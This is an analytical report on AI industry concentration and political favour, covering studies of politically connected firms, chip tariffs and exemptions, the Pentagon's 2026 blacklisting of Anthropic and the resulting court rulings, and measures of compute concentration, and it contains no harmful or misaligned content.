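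Morgan Stanley also found that opposition grows faster than a project's size. It thought that the data-centre companies Equinix and Digital Realty would meet less resistance because their facilities average roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. A company could stay under New York's 50-megawatt threshold with 49-megawatt sites, but it would need 21 of them to replace a one-gigawatt campus. If a campus had a 20 percent chance of approval at each site and a small data centre had a 60 percent chance, the campus developer would have to apply at five sites to have a better chance of at least one approval than the small developer has with one application.

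## Do politically connected firms gain when rules are unstable?

Political favour, where an official prefers one firm to another, is different from the advantage a large developer has because it can afford spare sites in several states. Studies from several countries show that politically connected firms gain from their ties, but few test whether they gain more when the rules are unstable. The best-documented AI case concerns a company that the government treated worse than its rivals.

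### How to recognise political favour

To test for political favour, a researcher has to find a government decision that benefited one firm, find a comparable firm that did worse, and show that neither a published general rule nor product quality explains the difference.

Suppose officials approve 20 of 100 tariff exemptions requested by the governing party's donors and 10 of 100 requested by other firms. Suppose also that a neutral reader applying the published criteria would have approved 16 of the donors' requests and 9 of the other firms'. Better requests then explain 7 percentage points of the 10-point gap, and the remaining 3 are evidence of favour.

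Lobbying can fail, or win a rule that helps a whole industry, so a large lobbying budget doesn't prove that officials favour a firm. A company that gets a tax break open to every data centre qualifies under a general rule, and one that wins a contract because its model is cheaper or better has won on merit. Favour is harder to judge when only one firm can meet a rule or when officials don't explain a decision. In those cases, the best evidence is usually what officials wrote at the time and whether they applied the same reasons to other firms, a comparison that can also reveal disfavour.

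### What studies of connected firms have found

*Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) examines how Indonesian share prices responded to rumours about President Suharto's health. A Jakarta consultancy had scored business groups from 1 to 5 on their dependence on him. Among 79 listed firms, the shares of the more dependent ones fell further during six bouts of rumours between 1995 and 1997. Investment bankers thought Suharto's sudden death would reduce the whole market by about 20 percent. In that case, Fisman's estimates imply that the most dependent firms would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent.

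The design is strong because a president's illness has little to do with how well a firm is run. It measures what investors thought the connection was worth, but it doesn't identify the decisions that made it valuable.

Mara Faccio's *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) covers 20,202 listed firms in 47 countries. A firm counted as connected if a large shareholder or top officer was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or was closely related to one. Fewer than 3 percent of firms qualified, but they made up nearly 8 percent of total market value. Share prices rose by about 1.4 percent on average when a new connection was announced. They rose more when a businessperson entered politics, and did not reliably rise when a politician joined a board. Hiring a former official may therefore be worth much less than having an owner in office.

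Laura Wellman's *Mitigating Political Uncertainty* (2017) comes closest to studying unstable rules. Wellman found that policy uncertainty reduced investment less at American firms with political connections, possibly because these firms can better anticipate what the government will do. But connected firms also tend to be larger, and large firms may cope better for other reasons. Wellman had to use statistical controls to separate the effect of connections from that of size, whereas Fisman could rely on an outside shock.

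In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Veljko Fotak and co-authors studied exemptions from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved about 15 percent of some 7,000 requests from listed companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's past donations to Republicans raised its chance of approval by about 4 percentage points, and a similar increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by about 3.4. This difference is hard to explain by firm size or lobbying skill, which should help donors to either party. However, an exemption applied to everyone who imported the product, so some of the benefit went to the applicant's rivals.

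| Study | What varied | Does it test unstable rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Fisman | The expected survival of a firm's patron | No, only the value of a connection |
| Faccio | Whether a firm had a connection | No |
| Wellman | Policy uncertainty, for firms with and without connections | Yes |
| Fotak and co-authors | Donations, under a new tariff with exemptions | Partly, since it has no stable tariff to compare with |

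### How access could become more valuable

Political connections are worth more when officials have discretion to grant exemptions. A company that imports $10 billion of servers a year under a 25 percent tariff would save $2.5 billion a year with an exemption. If its connections raise the chance of getting one by 4 percentage points, they are worth $100 million a year on average. If the tariff allowed no exemptions, they would be worth nothing until someone proposed changing the law.

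In this example, the frequency of rule changes doesn't affect the connected firm's average advantage. It is $500 million whether officials make one decision that covers five years or five yearly decisions worth $100 million each. The advantage comes from officials' discretion, so volatility adds to it only if it leads to more discretion. It may well do so, because officials who write rules in a hurry need a way to correct mistakes. GAO found in 2021 that American companies had filed about 53,000 requests for exemptions from the China tariffs, and that officials had denied 87 percent of them and had not fully documented how staff should decide.

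Early information, by contrast, has value only if the rules might change. In the earlier example, a data centre costs 100 and will be worth 130 under a good policy, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 under a bad one. A firm that learns the policy today builds only in the good case, for an average gain of 18. A firm without that information can wait a year, for a gain worth 16.4, so the information is worth only 1.6. But if a year's delay would cost 15, the uninformed firm does best to build at once for an average gain of 10, assuming it can't start small, and the information is worth 8. Access to officials should therefore matter most when policy is uncertain and delay is expensive, as is the case for AI infrastructure.

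Wellman's result is consistent with this, but it doesn't show what officials told anyone. A connected firm might also keep investing because it expects an exemption if the rules turn out badly.

Lenders may charge a connected firm less if they expect the government to rescue it. Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell compared 450 connected firms with similar unconnected ones between 1997 and 2002. Governments bailed out about 11 percent of the connected firms and 4 percent of the others. If a borrower has a 2 percent chance of defaulting each year, and the lender would lose half the loan in a default, the lender must charge 1 percentage point of interest to cover its expected loss. A one-in-four chance of a full rescue lowers that to 0.75 points, which saves the borrower $25 million a year on a $10 billion loan.

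It is less clear whether private lenders offer such a discount. Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian found in 2005 that politically connected firms in Pakistan borrowed 45 percent more than others and defaulted 50 percent more often, but government banks provided all of this preferential lending. For AI companies, the effect of connections on interest rates is almost impossible to isolate. That would require comparing loans to two borrowers with similar chips, tenants and guarantors but different relations with Washington, and no published pair of loans comes close to meeting those conditions.

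### Did the government do Intel a favour?

On 22 August 2025 the chipmaker Intel announced that the US government would invest $8.9 billion in exchange for 433.3 million new shares, a stake of 9.9 percent. About $5.7 billion of this was grants already awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and the rest came from a military chip programme. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, so its stake was worth about $1.9 billion more than it paid.

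Intel therefore gave up a tenth of the company for money it had expected to receive without selling shares. It gained certainty about payment, and the government dropped its right to reclaim earlier grants. But officials indicated that they would not ask the same of TSMC and Micron, which were increasing their American investment. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over ties to China. On these terms alone, Intel looks more like a weak company under pressure than a favoured one.

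The government's stake in Intel could still lead it to favour the company later. The government gains about $433 million for every dollar that Intel's share price rises, which gives it a reason to protect Intel from competitors or encourage customers to buy from it. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel less than a month after the government did, while Nvidia was negotiating over export licences. Nvidia's chief executive said the administration was not involved in the deal. However, Intel warned investors that government ownership could hurt its foreign sales, which made up about three-quarters of its revenue.

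### Exemptions from chip tariffs

In August 2025 Trump announced a tariff of about 100 percent on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that built in the United States or had promised to. He made the announcement beside Apple's chief executive, as Apple raised its pledge of American investment to $600 billion. With no published test of what counted as a sufficient promise, officials would have had to judge each company's plans, which would have given an advantage to a company with the president's attention.

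The tariff that took effect in January 2026 was much narrower. It charged 25 percent on certain advanced chips and exempted chips for American data centres and some other uses. The exemption depends on how the buyer uses the chip, so it is a general rule, even though the largest cloud companies benefit most because they buy the most chips.

An agreement with Taiwan that month also used a formula. A Taiwanese company building a factory in the United States could import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity, tariff-free, during construction. The Financial Times reported in February that officials planned to let TSMC pass its allowance on to customers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Smaller cloud companies would then depend on TSMC for an exemption, and because TSMC has commercial reasons to look after its biggest customers first, larger companies would have an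 advantage due to their size. To show political favouritism, a researcher would need to find a company that officials exempted and a similar one that they refused.

### Is the White House Accord a privilege or a burden?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for deciding what they will check.

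These obligations cost money and bring no announced exemption, contract or licence in return. Membership also doesn't reliably indicate good relations with the administration, since Anthropic is a member and is suing the government. Amazon and Microsoft clearly have access to officials but are not among the six.

The Accord could become a source of favour if officials began to treat its members more leniently in other decisions. A bank regulator does something similar when it accepts a good internal audit in place of an inspection, but under published rules that any bank can meet. It would be good evidence of favour if an AI company outside the Accord hired the same auditors as the six members, met the same standards and still got slower export decisions than they did.

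### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed.

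In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Because this was a general rule, refusing to buy from a company that rejected it would not have been disfavour. But at a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree within three days, and to stop it from working with other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

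Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's compute as well as its sales, because its cloud suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, it would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal letter was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only where they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. The three companies have since agreed to supply Anthropic with at least $276 billion of computing capacity, so the threat evidently did not drive them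 away. By comparison, the lost Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

### The government's reasons

Under Secretary Emil Michael made the case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said that Anthropic had wanted a say in operational decisions, had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during an operation.

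The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which supports the government's position, argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep a veto over lawful operations. This is a serious argument for choosing another supplier, because commanders need to know that a tool will work when they need it, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a war is fought.

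It is a weaker argument for the broader ban. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government then backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Michael had also told Amodei in an email on 4 March, after the designation, that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

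### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The label under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The label under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: left the label in force |
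| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the law, which concerns sabotage by adversaries and doesn't let him bar contractors from unrelated business. She accepted that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked.

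The Washington ruling came in a separate case, not on appeal from Lin's. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because it was his job to weigh the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

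Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

AI's unpredictability explains why a general might distrust it, but every model is unpredictable, so this can't explain why the government blacklisted only Anthropic. Anthropic differed from its rivals by refusing the contract clause, and Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised its concerns. That refusal can explain the lost contract, but not why the government stopped the housing finance regulator from using Claude or told contractors to end business with Anthropic that had nothing to do with defence. These wider measures are strong evidence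 of disfavour whatever the appeals court decides about the label, because a lawful decision can still single out a company.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The two companies' terms were not identical, because OpenAI also agreed to all lawful uses and relied on existing law for much of its protection. But if the Pentagon accepted much the same limits from OpenAI, its treatment of Anthropic is even harder to explain by those limits.

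Miller and Whitford (2026) report in *Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation felt across broader AI industry* that some competitors backed Anthropic's lawsuit, even though the designation gave them an opportunity, and warned that a risk to one company could threaten the others. These companies buy from, invest in and sell to one another, and the next administration could use the same power against a different firm.

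### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also expects it could face enforcement that similar rivals might not. The company says this could include selective use of the rules, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. Its open disputes include a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of the export controls that took two of its models offline in June.

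Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation even if it wins in court. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Lenders would value contracts less if they gave customers such protection.

These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic will suffer such treatment. Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding it, and firms that sell to governments often warn about political relations. The court record is much better evidence because it contains statements officials made before the lawsuit.

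Anthropic's case also suggests that governments don't simply sort companies into friends and enemies. In April 2026, while the government was defending the blacklist in court, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. A company with technology that officials badly want keeps some bargaining power even after a public quarrel. A smaller company in the same position might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

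### What happens when the government changes

Christian Leuz and Felix Oberholzer-Gee studied what happened to firms that had been close to Suharto after he fell in 1998. Many struggled to build ties with the new government, performed worse than other firms and turned to foreign investors for money.

The effect is smaller but visible in the United States. Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang used White House visitor records to identify companies whose executives had met senior officials in the Obama administration. The companies' share prices tended to rise after the meetings. When Trump won the 2016 election, shares in companies with good access to the outgoing administration did worse than those of similar firms. Fotak and co-authors' result for Democratic donors fits this pattern, since donating to one party became a disadvantage under the other.

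Firms can also lose political favour without an election. Elon Musk spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign and then worked in his administration, but the two fell out in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and shares in Musk's car company, Tesla, fell 14 percent in a day. By September 2026, another of Musk's companies, SpaceX, was one of the six companies in the White House Accord.

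A company that benefits from political favour now can lose as much under a later administration. If favour is worth $100 million a year until the next president takes office in January 2029, the company gains about $200 million. If there is an even chance that the next administration will leave it $100 million a year worse off for four years, its expected loss is also $200 million. A company can hedge by supporting both parties, but it may then get less from either.

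A lender has even more reason to be careful, because a five-year loan made in December 2026 will run for about two years under the current president and nearly three under the next. If the lender charges less because of the borrower's political connections, it is relying on the borrower's allies still being in office when the borrower gets into trouble.

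## Is AI capability becoming more concentrated, and is policy volatility a cause?

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated since early 2024, and use of them probably has too. Sales of AI services have become less concentrated, and no single company has all the leading models. It is much harder to show that unstable rules caused any of these changes, partly because the best data on chips stop at the end of 2025, before the rule changes of 2026. Political favour changes which firms get ahead, but it makes an industry more concentrated only if the firms it helps are already large.

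### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 score 2,800, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest firm. A monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice generally considers a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is about 3.6 for a score of 2,800.

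Often only the largest shares are known. In those cases, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, calculates a concentration score by adding the squares of the known shares. The other firms still count toward the total from which shares are calculated, but they add nothing to the score. Including their squared shares could only raise it, so the result is a minimum.

The concentration index also depends on what researchers count. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted business relationships between organisations. In computing and hardware, the top tenth of organisations had 86 percent of the relationships, but the index was only 540. A contract worth billions counted the same as a tiny one, and according to the paper, an index based on shares of revenue would probably be higher.

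### Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter of the world total.

Epoch AI divides chipmakers' sales among the buyers and converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing the chips' top speeds. Nvidia has disclosed that four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among those customers, then checks the estimates against their capital spending.

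Ownership is also getting harder to define. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies informally, because joint ventures and SPVs legally own some of them. For example, an SPV owns the racks that Anthropic leases with Broadcom's support. If deals like this replace purchases by hyperscalers, the hyperscalers' measured share could fall even while they guarantee much of the debt.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (the AI developer within SpaceX) 0.62 million. The estimates come mainly from power capacity and spending, and some are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

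These five labs used only about 38 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time, a total from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But the leaders are growing faster than everyone else. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If two labs together began with 20 percent of the world's total and these growth rates continued, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, since the labs can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long.

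Leases can concentrate the use of compute without changing who owns it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Counting those chips as Anthropic's instead of SpaceXAI's in the December 2025 figures would raise the index for the five labs from about 2,220 to 2,360.

### Who has the best models, and where are the chips?

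American developers have made every leading model since 2023, as measured by an Epoch AI index that combines capability tests into one score. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The top American developers have similar scores. In data published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. The index can't rank models that companies haven't released.

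The market for access to AI models has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the market's concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. The paper calls the market moderately concentrated, but it uses a threshold of 2,500 that American regulators replaced in 2023. Under the current standard, the market is still highly concentrated. The paper also gives the Chinese company DeepSeek 13 percent of the market. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The 13 percent may measure usage rather than revenue.

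Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent. Chinese companies' recorded purchases are about 5 percent of the world total, but that excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise that share to about 8.5 percent. In May 2025 Epoch AI put China's share of the computing power in large AI clusters at 15 percent, but it used a different method, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't show that China's share has fallen. The decline in Chinese companies' share of recorded purchases is better evidence of a fall.

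| What is divided | Index | Equal participants that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by owner, end of 2025 | At least 1,150 | At most 8.7 |
| Compute of the five American labs, December 2025 | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| All operating AI compute, by user, end of 2025 | At least 325 | At most 31 |
| Access to models, by seller, early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| AI chips, by country, since 2022 | At least 5,280 | At most 1.9 |

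Compute use is highly concentrated if the market is defined as five labs, but based on the known shares, it is not concentrated if the market is the whole world. The five-lab definition suits the question of who can train the most advanced models, because few other users are trying to. Its result is sensitive to the estimates. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its estimated range, the concentration index for the five labs would be about 2,450.

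### Three possible causes

Economies of scale could concentrate the industry even if policy had no effect. Matsuoka's model predicts that the cost gap between new systems and older, paid-off ones will narrow from 3.2 times in 2026 to 1.9 times in 2027 and then widen again. A new company would have to lose money for years before it had older, paid-off systems of its own. Matsuoka also expects the cost of training a leading model to rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030.

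The rising cost of training is the more convincing half of this argument. When the world's stock of compute triples every year, chips more than four years old make up only about 1 percent of it. Established companies therefore have to buy nearly all their capacity at current prices, just as new entrants do, though they can usually borrow more cheaply.

Unstable rules could instead help large, diversified firms whatever their politics, because these firms can hold sites in several states, guarantee a project's debt, or send chips to another market when one closes. If so, they should gain an advantage over smaller firms after a surprise rule change, even if they have quarrelled with the government.

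Alternatively, unstable rules could help politically favoured firms in particular. If so, a small firm with allies in office should do better after a rule change than a large firm without them, and it should lose that advantage when its allies leave office.

Suppose a surprise rule slows the growth of the firms exposed to it by an average of 4 percentage points. The explanations predict different patterns:

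| Type of exposed firm | Scale alone | Instability helps large firms | Instability helps favoured firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, favoured | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Large, not favoured | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Small, favoured | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| Small, not favoured | −4 | −6 | −6 |

Large firms could keep growing faster than small ones in all three cases, because they would still have their cost advantage. Their rapid growth is therefore no evidence that unstable rules helped them.

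Policy volatility also can't explain a pattern that existed before it. American developers already had the leading models in 2023, well before the export reversals of 2025. American policy does contribute to China's small share of chips, but mostly because the export controls are strict. A ban that never changed would also have reduced that share.

### Anthropic's growth under a hostile government

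Anthropic's growth is evidence against the view that political favour decides who grows. The president ordered agencies to stop using its technology in February 2026, and the Commerce Department's order in June took two of its models offline. Yet its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by the end of March, more than $47 billion by May, and about $68 billion in the third quarter.

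Court rulings account for little of that growth. The quarter in which revenue more than tripled was almost over when a California judge blocked the February measures on 26 March. Revenue kept rising after an appeals court left one of the Pentagon's labels in force in April. The California ruling may still have reassured suppliers that also sell to the military. The government withdrew the June order itself, before any court had ended it.

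Demand explains the revenue much better. Epoch AI attributes the surge in demand for leading models in early 2026 mainly to coding and to agents that carry out tasks. Businesses were buying far more than the government ever had.

Demand explains the early financing less well. According to Epoch AI, lenders assembled much of the nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Support from Google and Broadcom probably mattered more. Some lenders may also have committed before the February dispute, so this debt is a weak test of how lenders react to government hostility. The $63 billion financing in October is a better test, because lenders knew about both episodes by then. They lent more than before, though at higher interest rates, which other AI borrowers also faced.

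Anthropic's powerful partners have their own interests. Google and Amazon have invested in the company and sell it compute, so both would lose heavily if it failed. But Amazon's research into Fable's safeguards also led to the June order.

Anthropic's experience therefore shows that a company can grow while the government is hostile to it, but the hostility could still have reduced its revenue. If revenue were 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, Anthropic would be missing about $3.6 billion a year. A loss of that size would be almost impossible to detect in revenue that had grown more than sevenfold.

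OpenAI would be a natural comparison because it announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion in February. Monthly revenue figures for both companies would show whether customers moved from one to the other after the ban, but neither company publishes them.

### A favoured firm that fell behind, and small firms in trouble

Officials treated SpaceX's AI developer better than Anthropic in at least one respect, but this did not give it as many customers as Anthropic had. The July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates let the developer, which the rule called xAI, buy chips for use there without a licence, but left Anthropic off the list. Yet the developer had the least compute of the five American labs at the end of 2025, and SpaceX then rented a whole data centre to Anthropic. SpaceX earns a lot from that lease, so the company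 as a whole hardly failed. The comparison is imperfect because Elon Musk's relations with the president had been very bad a year earlier, and the lease came before the July rule.

Nvidia's China business shows how a large company can cope when a political bargain fails. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, and the company had made about 250,000 new ones by early March 2026. It then reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing's approval and moved the capacity to next-generation chips for American customers, according to the Institute for Progress. Nvidia could do this easily because it had already reported an expected backlog of $500 billion for newer chips. A chip company with one product and one foreign market would have had nowhere to move its capacity. This fits the view that instability favours diversified firms, although Nvidia could adapt largely because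 demand was strong.

It is harder to find a small firm that clearly lost a project or a loan because a rule changed. The neocloud Lambda had trouble raising money for its Kansas City data centre, but no published account attributes this to a rule change. Competition may have hurt smaller providers more than rule changes have. Matsuoka reports that investors sharply marked down neoclouds after Meta and SpaceX moved into renting out compute.

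Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, did lose a service because of a government decision, but the models returned within three weeks.

Worldwide spending on cloud services was 43 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 28, 20 and 15 percent of the market, but the neoclouds CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius were among the fastest-growing smaller providers. Their growth is evidence against the idea that unstable rules are driving neoclouds out of business. We can infer little from it about the smallest firms, which may abandon a project without announcing it.

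### When policy spreads capability out

Export controls can encourage foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates from the chips' rated speeds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. But it expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. The controls have therefore made China less dependent on Nvidia while barely reducing Nvidia's share of the world's supply.

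Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread capability more widely. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 runs on about ten H100s, according to Matsuoka. At a rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour, one copy would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. Many companies could afford that as protection against another order like the one in June.

Open-weight models have not been catching up steadily with the leading models. They were about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In cybersecurity, they trailed by six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had put that gap at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Matsuoka is more optimistic, judging that GLM-5.2 matches or beats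 the best closed models on some long coding tasks. Even if that is right, developers who download a model still need enough compute to train the next one.

Some restrictions slow the largest builders most. New York's pause applies only to data centres of 50 megawatts or more, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to the most advanced developers. In Epoch AI's illustration, a rule that cut the two leading labs' growth from fourfold to threefold a year would hold their share at 20 percent, when it would otherwise reach 80 percent.

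Limits on construction could also protect the largest data centre owners. If states stop new construction, existing data centres become more valuable, and hyperscalers own many of them. A moratorium could slow Google's growth but hurt a would-be competitor more, because the competitor has no existing data centres.

### A study that could separate the causes

Texas is a useful test case because the governor's halt to new grid connections on 3 August 2026 was largely a surprise. A researcher could measure each developer's exposure as the share of its planned capacity that was in Texas the day before. The researcher would also record each developer's size and its donations to, and meetings with, state officials before the halt, because ties formed in response to the halt would confuse cause and effect.

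The comparison would then be

change in growth = a + b × exposure + c × exposure × size + d × exposure × ties + e × size + f × ties

where the change is from the year before the halt to the year after. If size protects exposed firms, c is positive. If political ties do, d is positive. If only economies of scale matter, both are zero. The last two terms allow for large or connected firms growing faster for reasons unrelated to Texas.

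For example, suppose growth falls from 12 to 9 percent at large developers with Texas projects and from 12 to 11 percent at large developers elsewhere. The halt has then reduced growth at the exposed large developers by 2 percentage points. If growth falls from 8 to 1 percent at small developers with Texas projects and from 8 to 7 percent at small developers elsewhere, the halt has reduced growth at the exposed small developers by 6 points, which is 4 points more than at the large ones.

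The researcher should also check whether the two groups were growing at similar rates before August. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had already planned to audit some projects, so a few developers may have expected problems and changed their plans early.

Gina Hinojosa will replace Greg Abbott as governor in January 2027, which provides a second test of political ties. Developers close to Abbott should then lose any advantage from that connection, but the handover won't immediately change their size.

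The halt made the rules stricter as well as less predictable, so this study alone couldn't isolate policy volatility. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 could help rule out the direct effect of restrictions, because its caps on chip exports never took effect. If firms planning data centres in the countries facing caps cut back in the four months before the government dropped the rule, they were reacting to what they expected. Their response would still combine fear of a strict rule with doubt about whether it would arrive.

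Five labs are too few to compare by size and politics, and most large companies have some political ties. Individual projects would give a bigger sample, but perhaps not big enough. Suppose small developers with political connections have 30 projects and cancel 20 percent of them, while similar developers without connections have 30 and cancel 40 percent. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2, and the evidence would be weaker still if some projects shared an owner.

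### What data are missing

Researchers need figures on chip ownership and use for each quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only five American developers, so it can't show whether Chinese labs or smaller companies are losing ground. Its ownership data include a large group of unnamed "other" owners and don't record where the chips are.

They also need a record of failures. Richardson and colleagues' public dataset covers delays and cancellations but excludes the United States and ends in 2024. Rejected loan applications are private, as are most letters that impose export restrictions on a single company. Donations and lobbying are easier to trace than private conversations with officials.

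The Texas audit could fill one of these gaps, because developers have to disclose who owns their projects and what subsidies they receive. If the state publishes this information for each project, researchers could link each delay to a company and its political donations.
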